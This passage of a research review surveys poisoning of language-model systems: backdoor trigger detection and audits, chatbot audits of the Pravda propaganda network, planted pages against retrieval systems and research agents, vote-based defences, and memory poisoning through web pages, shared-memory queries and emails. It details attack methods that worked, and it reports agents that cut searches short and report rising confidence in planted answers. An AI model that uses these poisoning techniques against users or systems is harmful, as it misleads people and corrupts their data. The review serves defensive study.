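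A simpler method tested each of about 24,000 tokens on some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. The result therefore shows that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it, which is much easier than finding one. Testing single tokens takes 3.6 million answers per model, and testing every pair would mean 576 million candidates. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion.

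Other methods narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that phrases related in meaning to the trigger ranked highest for one backdoored model, though none of them activated the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how to read part of a trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. This requires a trusted copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

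Auditors who can only question a model are at a greater disadvantage. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models directly about their preferences, and a judge noticed something odd in every evaluation of the simple attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only if the question contained a politician's name. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model interrogates another, barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from the clean one. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested Petri and similar audits on models with a planted loyalty to one party and found that the loyalty evaded them.

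### What each defence needs to know

Retraining can repair a model even if nobody has found the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised form of safety training that removed backdoors more effectively in this way. Lee and colleagues' defence also reduced harmful responses to at most 12% in models that were already harmful at release. The most thorough remedy is to train again from scratch without the poisoned source, but the developer needs good provenance records to know which source to leave out.

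| Defence | What it requires | What the defender must know about the attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The training data | What distinguishes a poisoned example | Even full knowledge of Phantom Transfer exposed few examples |
| Rewriting | The training data and a trustworthy rewriter | Roughly what harmful content looks like | Preferences can survive in harmless text |
| Auditing by questions | Access to the model's answers | Which subjects to ask about | A backdoor stays hidden unless a question contains the trigger |
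| Auditing the weights | The weights, and for some methods a trusted earlier copy | Nothing specific for Microsoft's scanner, the feared behaviour for ToxScreen | Varied outputs and attackers who know the method |
| Defended fine-tuning | The weights and control of training | The kind of harm to prevent | Harms that the reference requests do not cover |
| Retraining from scratch | All the data and the full computing budget | Which source contained the poison | A poisoned source that nobody suspects |

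## The Pravda network and what chatbots repeat

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Russian websites that republish Kremlin claims as news. Researchers staged most of the known poisoning attacks, but this network has operated since 2022. Several organisations have tested how often chatbots repeat its claims or similar ones. Their results range from 5% to about 70% of answers, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things.

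### A news network with few readers

Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes 150 domains that target 49 countries in dozens of languages. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, includes subdomains in its count of 182 sites, which target at least 74 countries and regions.

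The sites copy and translate material from Russian state media, officials and Telegram channels, and produce no original reporting. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated their output at 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year, and thought the true number was higher. The pace may have slowed since then in some languages. The German broadcaster NDR counted over 800,000 articles on the German site in three years, or more than 700 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

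The evidence that the network is meant for AI systems is circumstantial. Hardly anyone reads it. NewsGuard cites an average of 955 monthly visitors for one of its English sites, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The pages are awkward for people to use but easy for crawlers to find, because the sites publish machine-readable directories of their articles. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But NewsGuard does not claim that he runs the network. A contractor trying to rank highly in search engines or impress a client with volume might also build much the same sites.

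More direct evidence of such plans comes from another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents, describes a proposal for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms.

### Why two audits in 2025 disagreed

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, put the figure at 5% a few weeks later.

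| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Language | English in the published examples | English |
| Answers | 450 | 416 (each question asked four times per chatbot in each of two countries) |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
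| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

Across the audits, the chatbots linked to the network's pages at fairly similar rates (last row), but how often they appeared to accept the claims varied far more. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this variation. NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. When NewsGuard asked why President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, which was never available in Ukraine, six of the ten chatbots repeated the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to the network.

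Differences in scoring widened the gap. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim, even if it also urged caution. Alyukov and colleagues did not necessarily do so, and they criticise NewsGuard for grouping these answers with those that repeat a claim without caution, and for not publishing all its prompts. Timing may also have mattered, because five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, and by April a chatbot that searched the web could have found NewsGuard's rebuttals.

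In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) measured how the wording of a question affects the sources chatbots cite. He asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. They cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to requests that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. The language of the question made little difference. Across all 300 answers, only two links led to the Pravda network.

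### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the links they found to data voids, which are questions on which few reliable pages exist. A chatbot that searches for an answer then has little except propaganda to use. They sorted their questions by how widely other media had covered the subject:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers that linked to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
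| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Obscure claims, mostly modelled on particular Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The study's overall figure depends on the chosen mix of well-known and obscure claims. The rate of links would have been zero in an audit of only well-known claims and 12.5% in an audit of only obscure ones.

The pattern is clear but rests on few independent cases. All 34 links came from five of the 52 pairs of chatbot and question, and Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the links. Data voids explain the links better than they explain the false answers. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, yet it never linked to the network. Those answers may have come from other websites, training data or hallucination.

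The study presents data voids as an alternative explanation to deliberate manipulation, often called "LLM grooming". The two can work together, since an attacker could publish on a subject because nobody else has. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, and that a campaign aimed at data voids would be more selective. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without targeting them. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi, writing in Lawfare, also uses data voids to explain how Russian falsehoods reach chatbots. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much of this the operators intend and how often ordinary users ask about such subjects.

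### The audits of 2026

The newest audits cover Russian propaganda more broadly, and one also includes claims from China and Iran. NewsGuard questioned six popular chatbots with web access for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

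The British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation that poses as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports the results in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies online disinformation, deliberately chose data voids for its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

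| Audit | Systems | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, August | 6 chatbots, in English | 15 recent false claims, each in a neutral and a leading form | About three quarters of answers debunked the claim |
| Demos, July | 5 models, in English, French and German | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | 52% rejected or debunked the claim; 16.6% treated it as legitimate or endorsed it |
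| GDI, October | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

GDI's figures include answers that repeated a claim in order to question it, which is partly why they look alarming. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. That comes to roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers about contested or false claims. Mistral also gave inconsistent answers when asked eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village, sometimes finding no evidence for the claim and sometimes stating it as fact.

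The Demos results may have little bearing on current chatbots. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral objected that they had tested a raw model instead of its finished assistant. The highest figure for citations comes from the think tank FDD (2026), which found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers, but its definition covered Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as Pravda.

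NPR's audit is the only one of these to compare chatbots with ordinary search. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google objected that such questions are rare. None of the audits shows how often people ask them, so this is a fair point about the risk to users. The share of debunks in NPR's audit was also higher than the 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, but NPR's questions did not include requests designed to produce misinformation, so the rise does not prove that chatbots have improved.

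### Learned in training or found by searching

When a chatbot repeats a claim, the answer alone rarely shows whether the model learned it in training or retrieved it during the conversation. A link suggests retrieval, but the model may already have learned the claim in training. A missing link does not rule out retrieval, because GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched the web without citing sources.

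The simplest test is to ask the same model the same question with web search switched off. If it still repeats the claim, retrieval is not the cause. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes an Estonian benchmark that tests models this way in English, Estonian and Russian. A tester should also include an invented claim that no website has published, because a leading question may be enough to make a model confirm a claim.

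The tester can check whether particular pages are responsible by leaving search on and removing those pages from the results. If the false answers then stop over many repetitions, the pages caused them. Dates also help, because a model cannot have learned from training about an event that happened after its training data ends. GDI's village is probably such a case, since the Russian claim dated from July 2026.

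The most direct evidence about training comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, the first sentence of a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. It did not reproduce articles from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that campaign's pages.

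DFRLab could not run a useful test on the Pravda network because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. It found that the number of English Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network will affect future models and cites the 250-document result, but that result was for a backdoor with a rare trigger. A false claim about a well-known event has to compete with a great deal of accurate reporting, although one about an obscure event may not. A model that can complete RT's text may also still reject the claim in it when asked.

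A conclusive test would compare two models trained on the same data, except that the network's pages would be included for only one of them. Only a developer could afford this at full scale.

The cause matters because a company can block a retrieved page immediately, but not a claim learned in training.

### Ratings and exclusion lists

A source rating lets a chatbot give a site less weight without removing it. NewsGuard gives the Pravda network 7.5 points out of 100. An exclusion list removes a site from search results or from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose developers left the Pravda network and domains under EU sanctions out of its training data.

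Blocklists work well against known sites but less well against the claims those sites spread. NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding domains and that its stories also appear on the sites it copies from. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted by an Azerbaijani site when answering questions in three languages. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 without the list and 13 with it, and the sample was too small to show whether the list affected agreement.

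Another objection is that exclusion lists give AI companies editorial power. Users can't see what a list has removed, and a company could extend it from covert propaganda to outlets that it or a government dislikes. That could easily happen, since a list based on FDD's broad definition would exclude Al Jazeera.

The reply is that no option is neutral, because a chatbot that searches the web already selects a few pages and ignores the rest. The company has this power with or without a list. It can make its choices open to challenge by publishing the list and the reasons for each entry. It can also rely on outside criteria, such as EU sanctions, or on a repository maintained by several organisations, as Maristany de las Casas proposes. This reply is convincing for the Pravda network, whose operator and methods Viginum has documented. It is weaker for openly state-run broadcasters, because a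 user may have good reason to ask what Moscow claims. For that user, a label naming the owner is more useful than removal.

### Showing sources and filling the gaps

Showing sources helps only if users can tell which ones to trust. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers linked to the network without using it to support a false claim. Only one of them identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and ten presented the network's claim as part of "conflicting reports". A warning can also come too late. In NPR's audit, Meta AI repeated an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and said only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR also cites research that found the cited pages didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

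Publishing reliable pages deals with data voids more directly and gives nobody the power to remove content. Researchers quoted by NPR found that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. NewsGuard found only 207 provably false claims behind the network's millions of articles, so the task is smaller than that volume suggests. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines pass warnings about data voids on to chatbots and work with news organisations to fill the gaps in advance.

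Rebutting a claim still takes much longer than inventing one, and few newsrooms will report that a particular village has not been captured. Where no reliable page exists, a chatbot can at least describe the evidence it has. In the answer GDI quotes about the Ukrainian village, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and reported finding no independent confirmation.

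## Poisoned pages in the search results of research agents

A research agent answers a question by searching the web several times, reading what it finds and writing a report with citations. OpenAI and Google both offer one called Deep Research. The audits of the Pravda network could rarely establish which page had caused a false answer. Researchers can instead plant false pages in closed collections or intercepted search results and compare the answers with and without them.

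### Being found and being believed

A planted page has to meet two conditions: the search must return it, and the model must believe it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. An attacker's chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(search returns the page) × P(model adopts the claim, if the page is returned)

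If a search returns a poisoned page half the time and the page misleads the model in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds 40% of the time.

Many retrieval systems turn the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and return the documents closest to the question. This closeness depends on what a document is about, not on whether it is true. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives the example of one document that places Mount Everest between Nepal and Tibet and another that places it in Spain. A search for the mountain's location can return both, so the model that reads them has to work out which is correct.

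Zou and colleagues planted five false texts for each of 100 questions in each of three collections, which held between 2.7 and 8.8 million genuine texts. The system retrieved five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, it gave the attacker's answer to between 91% and 99% of the questions. The team also tried simpler texts, with these results on one collection:

| Planted text | Planted share of the five results | Attack success rate |
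|---|---|---|
| The question itself | 100% | 3% |
| A false claim | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A false claim combined with text that matches the question | 96% | 97% |

The first text was always found but had nothing to persuade the model with. The second was persuasive, but the search often missed it.

In the last row, the attacker had planted almost all the results, so the model saw hardly any true text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only if the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. They can do so without being a majority of the results, because many retrieved texts don't address the question. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), the attack still succeeded in 41% of cases when the system retrieved 50 texts, at most five of them planted.

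### What one planted document can do

Newer tests limit the attacker to one or a few documents per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested simple question-answering systems that search once. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested agents that choose their own searches. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested security agents, which look for exploitable flaws in software and consult public write-ups for guidance.

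| Test | System | Planted per question or task | Other material available | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 1 | 115 to 9,139 genuine passages | 61% to 91% |
| Salesforce, page placed in the results | Agents using gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B | 1 | Ordinary search results | About 80% |
| Salesforce, page left for the agent to find | Agent using gpt-oss-120B | 1 | Over 100,000 documents | 22.9% |
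| Salesforce, pages on single facts | Agent using gpt-oss-120B | 3 | Over 100,000 documents | 18.5% |
| Park and colleagues, hacking exercises | Agents using Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini | 1 | No strong competing evidence | All 23 combinations of model and exercise |

Lu and colleagues present the false answer in their documents as a recent correction to the accepted one. In their example, newly catalogued studio contracts supposedly show that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Mr Willoughby in *Sense and Sensibility*. This worked better than a bare claim. The PoisonedRAG method succeeded in only 22% to 46% of cases when the team limited it to one text per question.

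The highest success rates come from an unrealistically small collection of fewer than 130 genuine passages and 100 planted ones. Nearly half of the retrieved texts were therefore planted, including some written for other questions. The test with 9,139 genuine passages is more informative. The search returned a planted document for only 66% of the questions, yet the attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of all questions, so the models adopted the false answer in more than nine out of ten cases in which they saw any planted text. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions, and the team tested no defences.

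Salesforce's results show how much depends on the first condition. The company used 641 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require several searches. If a page convinces the agent 80% of the time when the agent finds it, a success rate of 22.9% implies that the agent found the page for about 29% of the questions (22.9 ÷ 80).

The share of correct answers fell by 12.9 points, from 21.9% to 9.0%. That drop is well below the attack's success rate, so many of the successes were probably on questions the agent would have got wrong anyway. The planted answers were also unusually plausible, because Salesforce took them from mistakes other models had made on the same questions.

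On the open web, a new page competes with far more than 100,000 documents. An attacker can avoid this competition by adding text to a page that agents already read. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open research agents on 176 questions across 11 topics. The agents kept returning to the same few Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and similar pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on one topic.

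The researchers then intercepted the search results and edited the snippet of one such page, adding as few as 13 words to promote a chosen name. Agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs. When the altered snippet reached an agent, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the name. The attacker did not need to know the user's question or the agent's searches. Dropping all pages that the public can edit blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

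Researchers could not run the full attack on commercial agents, because that would have meant planting text on the live web. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and found none that had tested a commercial product from the planted page to the finished report. Success rates against the most widely used products are therefore unknown.

### Why an agent stops searching

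After each search, an agent either searches again or answers. A genuine page usually answers only one part of a hard question. For example, an agent may need three pages to identify a company that was founded in a certain town, changed its name twice and later bought a football club. A deceptive page can claim that one company meets all three conditions, so it seems to fit the question better than any genuine page.

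Salesforce found that agents made far fewer searches after seeing a planted page. They used most of the remaining searches to try to confirm the planted answer rather than to find other candidates. They often found no support but gave the answer anyway. Their stated confidence went up, so a user could not have relied on low confidence as a warning.

According to Salesforce, agents behave this way because developers often reward them for quick, plausible answers and not for careful checking. This would explain the behaviour, but the experiment did not test it by varying how the agents were trained. Whether the planted page appeared in the first search or the fifth made little difference. The larger model recovered slightly more often when the page came late, perhaps because it had already collected other evidence, but its accuracy stayed well below normal.

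In a long report, the false claim may then appear among dozens of correct citations, and Luo and colleagues point out that readers are less likely to notice it there. If the agent also saves the claim, it can affect later tasks, as the next section explains.

### Claims that nothing contradicts

Park and colleagues looked at which false claims an agent rejects. Their planted write-ups gave wrong technical information, for example that a built-in protection made a real flaw harmless. An agent that believed this would dismiss the flaw or attack it in a way that could not work. Each write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to produce. The researchers sorted the claims by what the agent could check them against:

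| Kind of claim | What could refute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code-verifiable | The program's code or settings, which the agent can read | Agents almost always rejected it |
| Knowledge-verifiable | What the model learned in training | Newer models rejected some claims that older ones adopted |
| Runtime-dependent | The behaviour of outside software, which the agent would have to run or inspect | Agents almost always adopted it |

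The team also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. The model rejected the claims about three well-known ones, including Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. The other eight were disclosed after the model's training data ended, and it adopted the false claims about seven of them. An earlier model had also adopted the false claims about the eighth, but Opus 4.6 rejected them, citing specific knowledge of the software.

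The classification fits the results so well partly because the researchers assigned the levels after seeing which claims the agents adopted. Classifying new claims in advance and then predicting the outcome would be a stronger test. The perfect success rate in the hacking exercises is also a worst case, since the agents had no strong competing evidence. The underlying explanation is still convincing, because a model can't refute a claim when neither its training nor anything it reads bears on it. None of the agents tried to verify the claims by checking the exact software version or running the program.

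Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, showed the same effect on live products in February 2026. He published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first, citing a nonexistent championship. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) quotes him as saying it took 20 minutes. According to his BBC article, which the Namibian Sun reprinted, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search repeated the ranking within 24 hours. Claude did not repeat it, and the other chatbots sometimes noted that it might be a joke.

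Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that his website gets little traffic. The test worked anyway because the subject was a data void. Gizmodo later found that Google's answer now said no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating, and that ChatGPT no longer credited him either. This informal test shows that a single article can be enough to plant a false answer when it is the only source.

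### A vote among pages

When a model reads ten pages together, one of them can undermine the other nine, for instance by describing their answer as out of date. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called RobustRAG to prevent this. The model answers the question from each page separately, and the software combines the answers. In the simplest version, which suits multiple-choice questions, each page's answer counts as one vote, so a planted page controls only its own vote, however persuasive it is.

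Suppose a search returns ten pages. Eight support the true answer, one supports a false answer and one is silent. If an attacker replaces m of the eight true pages with pages that support the false answer, the true answer has 8 − m votes and the false one has 1 + m. The true answer wins as long as

8 − m > 1 + m, which means m < 3.5

With three replacements, the true answer wins by five votes to four, but with four replacements it loses by four to five. In general, the true answer wins if there are fewer than (T − F) ÷ 2 replacements, where T and F are the original numbers of true and false votes.

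Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each page's answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and keeps the frequent ones. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords, without access to the pages. Another version gives the model each page separately and adds up the resulting next-token probabilities.

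The researchers used this counting to certify individual questions by proving that no attacker with a given number of pages could make the final answer wrong. They used ten Google results per question and allowed the attacker one page. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 7B answered 79% correctly without the defence and 78% with it, and the researchers could certify 69% of all questions. For short free-text answers, the certified share was only 26% to 38% across two models and two datasets. Questions without a certificate may still be safe. Actual attacks on the short-answer questions succeeded in at most 15% of cases with the defence, compared with up to 97% without it.

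Answering with the defence took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as answering without it. The defence can also work less well against other attacks. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that a similar vote cut its attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five pages and to 31.4% with ten.

Voting works best when a single page can answer the question. On a BrowseComp question, each true page supplies only one piece of the answer, so most pages read alone would yield no answer, while a planted page would supply a complete answer. Putting several pages in each group would help the model combine facts, but it leaves fewer votes, and one bad page can corrupt a whole group.

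### Where the count fails

The count protects the true answer only if enough of the returned pages support it. An attacker who fills the results wins the vote, and RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of ten pages are corrupt. Newer methods have the same limit. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares how each document changes the model's internal state and discards the outliers. Its proof that only clean documents remain assumes that most of them were clean to begin with.

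Copied pages also distort the count, because seven reprints of one false article count as seven votes. The guarantee holds only if the number of corrupt pages stays below a limit, which one person running many websites could exceed. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which agents were less likely to recognise suspicious evidence when fabricated pages supported each other. The defence Luo and colleagues propose, which tags claims with their sources, failed when the attacker spread the bait over several sites. Counting each original source once would be better, but requires provenance records.

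When only one true page exists, one planted page is enough to tie the vote and two are enough to win it. A filter that removes unusual documents can make matters worse by discarding the true page. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG, a defence that groups similar documents and removes suspicious ones, on questions about invented events that no model could have learned about in training. Even with no attack, TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%.

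Taking a vote across pages also offers no protection if the attacker has changed the criterion the agent applies to every page. Luo and colleagues planted pages that contained no instructions but introduced an invented measure for comparing products. The agents adopted the measure as a criterion, and the attacker's product became the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports. Software that looks for injected instructions did not stop the attack.

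Combining several checks makes a simple attack much less likely to succeed. *TriShieldRAG* screens documents when they enter the collection, when the system retrieves them and when the model answers. These checks cut the success rate of an attacker who ignored them from 79% to 1%, but the paper reports a negative result against an attacker who adapted to them.

### The same count for training data

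The same arithmetic can protect a model against poisoned training data. In a method called deep partition and aggregation, the developer divides the training data into separate portions, trains one model on each and combines their outputs by vote. A poisoned document is in only one portion, so it can change only one model's vote.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data and every answer requires running all the models, which is probably impractical for large language models. In the experiments described earlier, about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If those documents fell into 250 different portions of the data, a developer would need at least 501 models to guarantee the right answer (251 votes to 250), even if all the models agreed before the attack. Each would learn from about 0.2% of the data. Fewer models might still resist the attack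 in practice, because each portion would contain only a few poisoned documents, but this would not be guaranteed.

The guarantee also applies only when the vote produces a single decision. *RAGPart & RAGMask* explains that it therefore does not apply to the search step, where a system must choose several documents at once.

### Checking claims and declining to act

Park and colleagues tested two defences that require no change to the model. In one, they instructed the agent to separate claims it could verify using the available material from those it could not. On five exercises with runtime-dependent claims, the adoption rate fell from 100% to about zero. The agents marked the planted claims as unverified and based their plans on the program's source code instead.

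This worked because the source code gave the agents something better to rely on. Without other evidence, the instruction can make an agent more cautious but can't supply the right answer. Five exercises are also a small sample. Luo and colleagues got a less favourable result with research agents, where instructions to verify made their attack less successful but also made the reports clearly less useful.

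The other defence was to retrieve and compare several sources. Park and colleagues report that agents adopted false claims substantially less often when correct competing documents existed, but give no figures. When no correct document existed, more searching only returned more weak material. Park and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to both defences, for example by publishing the same false claim in several places or by making it look as if it came from the code.

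An operator could also restrict the agent to established sources. For an old flaw such as Log4Shell, this would exclude little useful information. But those sources may not yet cover a flaw disclosed yesterday, and the reason for using the agent is to find fresh public write-ups.

When an agent's plan depends mainly on a claim it cannot verify, Park and colleagues recommend that it look for more evidence or leave the decision to a person. The voting rule gives a rough measure of how much evidence is enough. If the vote is eight to one, three pages could be replaced without changing the result, but if it is one to none, a single replacement would reverse it. An agent that only writes a report can still include such a claim if it names the source, but one about to run commands or abandon an investigation should present its plan as provisional and wait. For the seven recent vulnerabilities,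 a human analyst could have settled the matter by testing the software.

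## False facts planted in an agent's memory

If an agent reads a false claim on a page and saves it to memory, the claim can mislead the agent again weeks later. Memory poisoning means getting a false fact or harmful instruction into that memory.

### Where the record of the source is lost

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 demonstration by Faizan for the security company Forcepoint, shows how a web page can plant a false fact in a travel assistant's memory. The assistant looks up travel news and opens an attacker's page about bad weather. Text near the bottom of the page, hidden from human visitors, names an invented firm, ABC Travel Support, as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the fake firm.

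Faizan published a short program that simulates the attack. Its code shows what becomes of the source at each step:

| Step | What the software does | What happens to the record of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Converts the page to plain text | Hidden text now looks the same as visible text |
| Writing | Copies the claim into a memory file | The file notes that the claim came from an outside page, but not which one |
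| Storage | Keeps the claim until a question needs it | The note stays attached, marked "unverified" |
| Retrieval | Finds memories that concern travel | The note is still attached |
| Action | Puts the wording of the memory into the answer | The software leaves the note out, so the user never sees it |

The program therefore had the warning it needed but did not use it. A source label helps only if it reaches the model or person who makes the decision.

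Faizan calls the program a concept. It contains no language model and finds the claim with search patterns written for this one page, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't show how often it would work on a real assistant. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that the method has worked on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Faizan's program uses none of these products.

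### Poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called MINJA on agents that run on real language models. The attack applies to agents whose users share one memory, such as an assistant for hospital staff. The agent saves each question with the reasoning that led to its answer. When a similar question comes in, it retrieves a few of these records and uses them as worked examples.

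The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions. To make the agent confuse patient A with patient B, the attacker asks about A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and saves the question and reasoning in its memory. The attacker then asks more questions, gradually shortening the claim until it is gone. The latest records contain normal-looking questions about A but reasoning that still leads to B, so a nurse who asks about A may get B's prescription.

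The team tested six combinations of agent, model and dataset, each with nine pairs of a victim term and its replacement. They mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions left a malicious record in the agent's memory, and the attack succeeded on 76.8% of later questions about the victim term. The attack's success rate ranged from 57% on one hospital database to 99% for a shopping agent.

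Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) object in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that a hospital system in real use would already contain many correct records. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent with one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false claim. In some runs the memory started empty, and in others it started with six correct records, two of them about the victim.

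| Model | Empty memory, 3 records retrieved | Six correct records, 3 retrieved | Six correct records, 10 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.7% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9% | 0% | 27.3% |

The middle column supports the objection, but the last column shows that the protection is fragile. With Llama, nearly all the false records still entered the memory. They did no harm while the agent retrieved only three records, but became dangerous again when it retrieved more.

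Sunil and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, with two to four attack questions instead of 15, and their agent compared questions by spelling instead of meaning. In the original experiment, Dong and colleagues started their hospital agent with four correct records, not an empty memory, and varied the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100. Increasing the number of harmless questions cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital database, but the rate stayed above 80% on the other database and the shopping site.

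Whether the correct records mention the victim may explain much of the disagreement. None of the harmless questions in the 2025 study did, whereas two of the six records in the 2026 study did. An agent that has often handled patient A has good examples to retrieve, but it has none for a patient admitted this morning, which leaves the equivalent of a data void in its memory.

### Poisoning a private memory by email

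Outsiders can also plant false facts in a private memory if the agent reads the user's mail. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests an attacker who can only send emails and calendar invitations to an office assistant. In one scenario, an email claims that a colleague has a new email address. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

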